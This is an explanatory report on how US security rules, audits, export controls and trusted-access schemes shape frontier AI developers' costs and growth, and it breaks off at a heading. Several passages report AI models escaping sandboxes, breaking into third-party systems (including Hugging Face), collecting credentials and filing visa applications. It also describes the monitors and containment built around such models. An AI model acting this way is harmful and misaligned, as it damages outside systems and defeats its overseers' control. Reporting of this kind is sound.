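# How government security requirements and access controls shape frontier AI developers' growth and financing

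## How frontier AI developers grow, and why governments restrict their models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train these models. Training takes enormous computing capacity ("compute"), which developers pay for with sales revenue and investors' money. The US government also treats frontier models as sensitive for national security. An executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, required developers to report to the government on their most capable models, and in 2026 the government's measures became more forceful. It has asked to test new models before release and has influenced who may use them, and in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using two models already on sale. Access controls are rules or technical measures that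 limit who may use a model, or which of its abilities they may use. These controls matter financially because frontier developers commit to their costs years before the income arrives.

### The growth cycle

The cycle begins with outside money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had raised $141.1 billion by June 30, 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger TheZvi. (An S-1 is the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.) Its stock-market listing in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to the reporter Andrew Moran.

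The developer then commits to paying for compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so the company has to guess that far ahead how much it will need for customers it does not yet have. The resulting contract, called a compute commitment, requires the developer to pay whether or not revenue arrives. Anthropic's commitments and leases stood at about $895 billion at the end of September.

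When the computing capacity comes online, the developer divides it between training the next model and running current models for customers, most of whom pay by usage. Revenue from these customers, and the investment that its growth attracts, pay for even more computing capacity and a larger model.

Amodei gave Patel an example with deliberately rough numbers, in which a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns a profit of $2 billion over its life. But that same year the company spends $10 billion training the successor, which leaves it $7 billion short. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he said. A company could stop training and keep the profit, but Patel guessed that the profit would last about two months, until rivals had something better. A developer also can't put all its compute into training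 because, Amodei said, it could not raise money or sign the next compute deal without revenue.

Anthropic's accounts for 2025 look much like the toy model. It took in $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), and its operating loss exceeded $8 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026). It therefore spent roughly $2.75 for every dollar it earned. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue reached $33.24 billion and the operating loss shrank to $1.3 billion, or about $1.04 spent per dollar earned. The net loss for those nine months was $104 billion, but that figure is a poor guide to whether the cycle is turning, because $94.3 billion of it was a non-cash charge that came mainly from a rise in the company's own valuation.

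So the cycle was turning, and fast. There are still at least three places where it can break.

One is delay. Models that Anthropic had released in the six months to September 30 produced over 80% of its third-quarter revenue (OnlyCFO, *Anthropic's S-1*, 2026). Revenue that quarter was about $17 billion, so those models earned about $4.5 billion a month. Delaying a release by a month would cost less than that, because many customers would keep paying for the older model. But some would switch to a rival's newer one, and the compute bills would still be due. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of one new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026).

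Losing customers also hurts developers because their compute costs are fixed. In another of Amodei's examples, a developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, uses half of it to serve customers who pay $150 billion, and makes a $50 billion profit. Losing a third of that revenue would eliminate the profit. In his more drastic example, a company buys $1 trillion of compute expecting $1 trillion in revenue, gets $800 billion, and goes bankrupt. Anthropic's customers can leave quickly, since around 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid by use. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its nine-month revenue.

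A developer might lose little revenue when an access control bars some of its customers, because others may be waiting for the compute. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). If so, it could sell a barred customer's capacity to someone else, and only a restriction on the scale of a general shutdown would leave machines idle. But outsiders can't easily tell how much unmet demand there is. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports a calculation by the analyst Henry Blodget that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. Either a shortage of compute or a shortage of demand could explain that slowdown.

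The last weak point is the price of capital. If lenders want higher interest, or shareholders want a larger stake for the same money, the developer buys less compute, trains a smaller model than planned and has less to sell two years later. This is the slowest of the three effects and the hardest to observe. Anthropic has ample cash for the short run, with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) explains that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup what it has promised to spend. It will have to keep investors' confidence until it reaches that level.

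### Why governments came to see models as sensitive

The most immediate worry is hacking. A model that can find a flaw in software can help the owner repair it or an intruder exploit it. In May 2026 Anthropic showed members of a House committee its Mythos model finding such flaws, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Attackers had already used less capable models by then. Anthropic reported that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets, an account cited in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the London defence think tank RUSI.

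Models have also broken into systems without an attacker directing them. During Anthropic's security exercises, a misconfigured test environment gave four of the company's models access to the internet, and they entered real third-party systems without authorisation. One of them gained administrator access and collected credentials.

It remains unclear how much restricting frontier models achieves. The Chinese group had built its own software around the model, so the operators' skill mattered too. RUSI also argues that open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, have been closing the gap on tests of hacking ability.

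Theft is a separate worry. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The developer enforces its access controls on its own servers, so they are of little use against a thief who runs the model elsewhere. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), includes protection from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" in its stated policy.

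A rival can also acquire a model's abilities without stealing anything, by opening an account, asking the model many questions and training its own system on the answers. This practice is known as distillation. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that two members of Congress introduced a bill on October 22 that would have NIST, the federal standards agency, define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for stopping them.

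Distillers pay for access, so a developer that enforces its rules more strictly gives up revenue. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. OnlyCFO takes this to be mostly distillation, which may be right, but Anthropic's category covers any breach of its usage policies or commercial terms, so the distillers' share could be much smaller.

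### Infrastructure, arms and banks

People who argue about how to treat frontier models often compare them to something governments already know how to handle, such as power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, arguing that public and private services already depend on it and that one attack could spread across several industries. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* summarises the case.

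Frontier AI resembles critical infrastructure in that people depend on it and a handful of companies provide it, but the policies for each serve different purposes. Infrastructure policy aims to keep a service running for everybody, and designating frontier AI as critical infrastructure would bring federal help with security. Most restrictions on frontier models instead limit who can use them. Many utilities can also recover security costs through regulated prices, while frontier developers have no assurance that they can recover theirs.

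The comparison with arms fits better in some ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the June 2 order's approach to the treatment of dual-use goods, such as lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses and are covered by an international export-control agreement. Frontier models also have both kinds of use, and the government is similarly concerned about who abroad obtains them. Export law also applies within the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export". This is a real difficulty for companies that employ foreign researchers.

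A company that sells a laser hands it over, but a frontier developer keeps its model on its own servers and can cut off a customer later. A government can therefore order the developer to do so long after the sale, although nobody can recall model weights once they are stolen. Arms makers also sell largely to governments, whereas government contracts brought Anthropic under 2% of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Weapons-style controls on AI models therefore mainly affect commercial trade.

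Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and whether the firm may serve them, come from banking. The parallel with AI is fairly close, because in both industries the firm is in the best position to notice a dangerous customer but loses business by checking. Developers have gone further with trusted access schemes, which give vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. Banks are also licensed and permanently supervised, and in return they have deposit insurance and can borrow from the central bank in an emergency. Frontier developers have neither this oversight nor comparable support if a restriction drains their revenue.

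No US law designates frontier models as critical infrastructure. SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a commentary that wants the government to act, concedes as much in its opening line. No federal law sets up a licence for frontier models either. Officials have instead put together a treatment from separate powers, most of which predate the models:

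- The June 2 order created the category of covered frontier model, a model whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold, and set up a voluntary pre-release review, in which the government tests a model before the developer releases it. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.
- The Commerce Department used export-control law for its June 12 order to Anthropic.
- The Defense Department, which now also goes by Department of War, used purchasing law to make a supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that a supplier threatens national security, which shuts it out of defence work.
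- States have added their own laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) points to California and New York, and Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

A House bill introduced on November 10 would make the federal review mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, but it has not become law. In the European Union, by contrast, a published statute gives the AI Office powers to demand information and evaluate models. RUSI argues that without a common standard each American developer bargains with the government on its own, and that a company already labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse a "voluntary" request. Two developers with similar models can therefore expose investors to quite different political risks, and investors cannot gauge those risks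 from any single statute.

The requirements and restrictions fall into five kinds, and they touch the growth cycle at different steps.

| Requirement or restriction | Who imposes it | Step of the cycle it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards, audits and incident reporting | States by law; federal agencies through voluntary standards; developers on themselves | Training, through added cost and delay |
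| Identity checks and restricted access for users | Mostly developers, with federal influence over the choice of trusted partners | Selling access |
| Pre-release review | The National Security Agency and other federal agencies, by voluntary agreement | The gap between training and first sales |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Selling access; also training, where foreign staff lose access |
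| Exclusion from government purchasing | Defense Department | Selling access to the government and its contractors; raising money, if investors take fright |

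## Security standards, audits and incident reporting

A frontier developer would need strong security even if no government asked for it, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product without paying for the training. But security takes up computing capacity that could train models or serve customers, and a serious failure can stop training. The clearest evidence of these effects comes from precautions developers took voluntarily. American states have added legal duties, though their fines are tiny compared with a frontier developer's revenue.

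### What a developer has to protect

Weights are usually stored in data centres, which hold the specialised chips that train and run models. Developers sometimes also keep copies on researchers' own hardware, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Protecting the weights therefore starts with limiting how many employees can access a copy. The developer also has to vet those employees and secure the buildings, chips and software involved.

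Know-how is harder to guard because it is spread across many people and documents. A rival that learns how a developer trains its models can skip many expensive experiments. The research organisation RAND identified 44 ways an attacker might obtain this knowledge. It still considers the problem manageable, and suggests that most frontier developers may already take the more basic precautions.

Contractors are another weak point. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began, according to the blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap*. This was less serious than a theft of the model's weights because Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

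Developers also have to contain the models themselves. They train and test them in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a model away from outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Critics often ask why companies don't just disconnect the models from the internet. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, quoted in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), answered that training draws on many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments.

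### RAND's levels and the standard built on them

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND asked what it would take to protect weights from different kinds of attacker. It sorted security into five levels, according to the strongest attacker that each should stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities.
3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
4. Routine operations by the leading hacking institutions, mostly those of states.
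5. The top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

*Threat Model*, part of the 2026 standard for reaching level 5, describes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their techniques would be years ahead of those publicly known, and they could use access that a state had built up over decades. A state might well consider the money well spent if it obtained something like the $10 billion model in Amodei's example.

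*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that frontier developers are at about level 3, so they could stop criminals and dishonest employees but not a determined state. This is a blogger's judgement, not an audit result.

RAND's levels have since become the basis for a more concrete standard. The SL5 Task Force has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It aims to produce a technical roadmap and a standard for level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in May 2026. The standard's website, also titled *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), lists 43 controls adapted from a NIST catalogue of security controls. The goal is to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

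This first version focuses on facilities, hardware and workforce because developers have to plan those years ahead. Developers are already signing contracts for the buildings they will use in 2028. They can pay now for level 5 protection, which no US law requires, or leave it out and risk having to refit the buildings later.

The government could take on part of the work. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. The programme would give American companies the option of level 5 security in case the country needs it, and protect them from most other attackers in the meantime.

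### What security costs in money and time

OpenAI has begun running automated monitors on its stronger models whenever they are trained or tested with tools such as browsers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. At that rate, a developer that spent $10 billion a year on running models under such monitoring would spend another $2 billion on the monitors. The percentage varies substantially between kinds of work and could be quite different for models that serve customers.

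Monitoring can also interrupt research at OpenAI. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer. Many other research tasks had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, and OpenAI wrote that the effort had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

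A second pause followed a month later. On September 20, a model in training gained access to the internet, which OpenAI's safety argument for the run had assumed was impossible. The company stopped the run. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Training restarted on October 1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

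The cost of those eleven days depends on whether the machines had other work. In Amodei's example, a developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. If all its training machines stood idle for eleven days, it would waste about $1.5 billion. OpenAI probably lost a smaller share of its budget, because the pause covered only its most capable models and it could give some of the machines other work. Security testing also needs a lot of computing. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the July incident, OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power on AI agents that searched its training environments for weaknesses.

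The delay to OpenAI's products is harder to estimate, and it may be longer than the pause. The company decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident, so it may have lost much of what it had spent on that run. It also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until the model could meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases. Slower releases can be expensive, because a developer like Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models.

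The two pauses give some idea of what a developer would lose under a rule that made it stop training after every containment failure. They don't show what developers lose because of regulation, since OpenAI presents both pauses as its own decision.

When training resumed, OpenAI kept its frontier models off the live internet. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler had warned that separating data centres from the internet would in effect mean stationing research teams inside them, "in Iowa or elsewhere in the world", as InfoCom paraphrases him. He doubted that the security benefit would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. OpenAI took a less drastic approach and built a large offline copy of web pages for the models to use. It says that training and most testing don't need the live internet. OpenAI was also not acting alone, since Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest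 models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced the change.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration. Such a rule could add another delay to the growth cycle, well before a model is ready for release.

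### What states and the European Union require

No single federal law covers security standards, audits and incident reporting. The broadcaster CNA explained in September 2026 that a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behaviour has caused a data breach, harmed consumers or affected investors. Some states have introduced their own rules.

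California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies the power to check. Compliance therefore probably costs little for a company that already has a security programme. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has chapters on security risks, incident response and outside reporting.

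New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same revenue threshold but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to a survey of the new laws by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. A developer that operates in all three states will have to prepare for the shortest deadline.

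The fines are too small to give a large developer much reason to comply. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. For a developer right at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a hundred maximum fines in California would cost it about 13 hours of revenue. The published frameworks may matter more, because customers, investors and prosecutors can compare them with what the company does.

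The EU's AI Act, which allows far larger fines, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how a company can meet this duty. Companies that don't sign the code must still meet the duty. Signatories must plan for attacks by insiders and by outsiders other than states, which is close to RAND's level 3. They must also plan for any other attackers they expect, and report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, within five days.

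Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. Actual fines may never come close to the 3% limit.

### Auditors and outside evaluators

Investors and regulators learn little from an audit if the auditor is incompetent or depends on the company. On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate who may audit AI systems. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits for compliance with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or staff an audit with anyone who was responsible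 for the same matter at the audited company within the past 12 months.

These California laws do not require developers to buy an audit, but having one can reduce their legal liability. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the state was setting up its own system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Companies could then face different audit rules in different places. OpenAI supported both laws.

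On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside frontier companies.

Some developers have given outside evaluators access without such an order. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI arranged for four outside organisations, including METR, to work inside the company within agreed limits. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

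This kind of access makes an evaluation more believable, but it complicates security because protecting weights and know-how means letting fewer people near them. Each embedded evaluator is one more person the developer has to vet and watch. The added risk is small with six evaluators, but it would grow if several states and the federal government each wanted their own inspectors.

### The White House Accord

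The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed to four layers of control:

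- Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep the models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company resolves what they find.

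The accord probably added little cost, because the companies were already doing much of what it covers. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that several of the practices were already in place at the six companies. *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, argues that every signatory already had all four layers and that the companies had spent September publicly demanding binding federal oversight. It also notes that the accord has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves.

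The administration sounded tougher in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. The government processed none of them. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, responded by telling all AI companies to report security incidents immediately and fix them. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says the task force called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but notes that the reported demand came with no penalty and no means of checking compliance. The defence official Emil Michael is to build a reporting system, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). For now, a developer that ignored the demand would mainly risk angering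 officials who have other powers over it.

### How the Federal Trade Commission could enforce a promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on some voluntary promises because it enforces consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. According to CNA, that could cover a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. For example, if a signatory of the accord falsely told customers that an independent auditor checks its controls, the FTC could accuse the company of deceiving them, even though no federal law required it to hire an auditor.

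The FTC would find some parts of the accord easier to use than others. After a breach, a company could plausibly maintain that its internal controls had been "robust", but it would struggle to explain a missing auditor or board committee. The companies did commit themselves in fairly plain words. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes their statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it.

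Punishment would probably be slow, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually seeks a settlement that places the company under a binding order, and it can pursue fines if the company then breaks that order. Facebook, for example, agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order.

The FTC was already investigating AI companies when the companies signed. It had opened the inquiry over the summer, and on October 14 it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and requires documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Marketing materials matter in a deception case because investigators can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. The FTC also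 plans to compel senior executives to answer questions and to send demands to outside AI organisations. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

For now the inquiry mainly takes up executives' time and requires the companies to pay legal fees. It could end without any action, but the FTC's past cases over computer security breaches have led to billions of dollars in settlements, as Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus* reports, citing Bloomberg. State attorneys general can sue under similar state laws. A group of them sued OpenAI on the day the subpoenas went out, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

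The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he can press for the use of existing laws instead of new ones. He has warned that companies might use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He is therefore unlikely to support a comprehensive security regime, though he is investigating the companies that say they want one.

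### Four ways to enforce security

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that a regime depends on four elements: an institution with the authority and expertise to lead it, security requirements, a way of verifying compliance, and enforcement. The White House Accord is weak on all four. No institution runs it, its requirements are general, it does not specify who the auditors will be, and companies that fall short face no consequences.

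Mitch and colleagues outlined three regimes for AI and a looser arrangement based on self-regulation. They rated each on security, likely compliance and burden on industry. They did not rate speed, which depends largely on the legal and organisational steps each approach needs.

| Approach | Burden on developers | Steps before it can start | Security achieved | Likely compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
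| Government-enforced standards for all high-risk developers | High | An act of Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department | High | High |
| Security authorisation for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | New purchasing policy, but no new statute | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Low | Agreement among competitors | Medium to low | Medium to low |
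| Self-regulation with government help | Low | None | Low | Low |

The burden ratings need a qualification, because in 2026 OpenAI paused training twice and took on the 20% monitoring overhead under self-regulation. Mitch and colleagues wrote that self-regulation imposes no burdens on developers, which is true in the sense that nobody compels them. A compulsory regime would change who has to bear these burdens. A careful developer might prefer rules that made its competitors bear the same costs, although fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies.

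Authorisation for federal use needs no new law, which makes it look like a good compromise in the table, but the penalty is the loss of federal sales, a tiny part of Anthropic's business. A developer in that position could leave the scheme if meeting the standard cost more than the contracts were worth. Authorisation would work better if private customers also began to ask for it.

Only government-enforced standards score well on credibility, but they would also take the longest. At the state level, Illinois passed its audit requirement in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. By then, developers will probably have replaced the models they sell today several times. Government standards would have to specify what a developer must achieve, because detailed technical instructions would go out of date quickly.

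Industry certification could start sooner, but it carries legal risk. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Competitors can probably agree fairly safely on how to test a sandbox, but an agreement that they all stop training after a serious incident would be much riskier. A developer that wants to pause may therefore have to do so alone, as OpenAI did.

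## Identity checks and restricted access for users

Guarding a model's weights does not stop a customer from opening an account and asking the model for help with an attack. Frontier developers first responded mostly by blocking risky requests from everybody, which also hindered people who repair software. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began lifting some of those blocks for users who prove who they are. No federal law requires developers to run these checks. They reach only a small part of either company's customers, so they have probably cost little revenue so far, and a rule about keeping customers' data caused more trouble than the checks did.

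### The trusted access schemes

OpenAI announced its scheme on February 5, 2026, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. The company said the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer fixing the code or from someone planning to attack it. Individuals could verify their identity to get past some blocks, and security teams could ask for more permissive models. In April, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members of the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests.

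The scheme is now called Daybreak. It has a Blue tier for common defensive work and a Red tier that gives approved organisations specialised models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September 3. OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for groups such as water utilities and community banks, so for now it is funding some of the scheme's uptake itself.

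OpenAI later told individual members to sign in with a hardware security key, a small device that stores a secret nobody can copy. The deadline was September 1, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, though OpenAI now gives October 1 for existing members. Anyone without a key goes back to standard access. The rule protects a vetted account from a thief who has only the password, but it can't stop a member from lending someone the key.

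Anthropic first limited its Mythos Preview model to a much smaller group. In April 2026 it announced that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They received up to $100 million in usage credits, after which the price was $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generated.

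In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. By then the first 50 or so had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such abilities. On October 6, it expanded the Cyber Verification Program, an existing scheme for security professionals, from one level of access to three and added Mythos models. It said Glasswing members would move to the top tier. Anthropic's description of the programme does not give the total membership.

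Ordinary users rarely face identity checks. Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask for a passport or driver's licence since July 8, but SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a spokesman's explanation that this concerned a small subset of flagged accounts, whose owners could use the check to appeal. OpenAI has gone further with businesses. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* describes a check on organisations that want to build on OpenAI's latest models.

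All of these measures were voluntary, including the hardware keys, though the US government now helps to review applicants for Anthropic's top tier.

### From application to appeal

Applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* start by submitting an identity document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original passport, driver's licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. A successful check shows that the applicant looks like the person on a government document, but not who will use the account later.

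The developer next checks the applicant's employer. The company supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and normally applies from an account on its own email domain. This shows that the company exists and that the applicant can use one of its email addresses, but little about who controls the company or whom it works for.

Anthropic therefore wants more evidence from penetration-testing firms, which test clients' defences by trying to break in. An established firm can show an industry accreditation or a public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report or client reference. A front company could meet the first requirement by waiting a year, but the others would be harder.

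Nationality is hard to establish from identity documents. A passport shows one citizenship, but its holder may have another. A driver's licence usually doesn't show citizenship, because foreign residents can get licences too. Anthropic accepts either document, so it can verify people's identities without learning their nationality.

A billing address is even weaker evidence, because it shows only where a customer receives statements for a payment card. Relying on it would admit a Canadian engineer in Seattle and exclude an American in Berlin. A company in Ohio may also pay a single bill for employees of twenty nationalities. To exclude foreign nationals, a developer would need proof of citizenship from each person using the account, and sometimes proof of immigration status, since export law generally treats permanent residents like citizens. The gap between billing information and proof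 of citizenship explains why an order against foreign nationals led to a worldwide shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

Anthropic considers whether an organisation could pass the model's abilities on to others, whether a government could compel it to share them, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A passport would not reveal these circumstances, which bear more directly on the danger, but assessing them depends on the reviewer's judgement.

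Applicants also state how they intend to use their access. Nobody can verify an intention, but a written statement gives the developer something to enforce. Under OpenAI's terms for organisations, a false answer is a material breach of contract. The customer must also cover third parties' claims arising from prohibited use of its access, without the usual limit on liability. These terms should deter a bank more than a criminal gang abroad.

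The developer then decides which abilities to unlock. Anthropic has three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. Individuals can apply for this tier only.
- Red Team Access allows authorised break-in tests and the development of working attacks, for up to 75 people per organisation.
- Specialized Access is for up to 25 people who test systems such as power grids or flight software.

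Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Software that screens requests can enforce some of these limits, but it can't verify whether a target's owner has agreed to a test.

Anthropic aims to answer Defense applicants in two days and Red Team applicants in two weeks, but high demand has made Red Team applicants wait longer. By default, members must let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers. These records can reveal a pattern of misuse, but not what someone does with an answer after copying it elsewhere.

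Developers can easily remove a user's access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days and keep using its general models in the meantime, and users with banned accounts can appeal through a form. OpenAI can suspend an organisation without a refund. Its support staff can't override a failed identity check or give details about why it failed.

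OpenAI admitted that it had removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue members after correcting a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. A consultant who had built a business around the model could lose access this way through no fault of their own, and neither company offers an independent appeal.

### The fight over data retention

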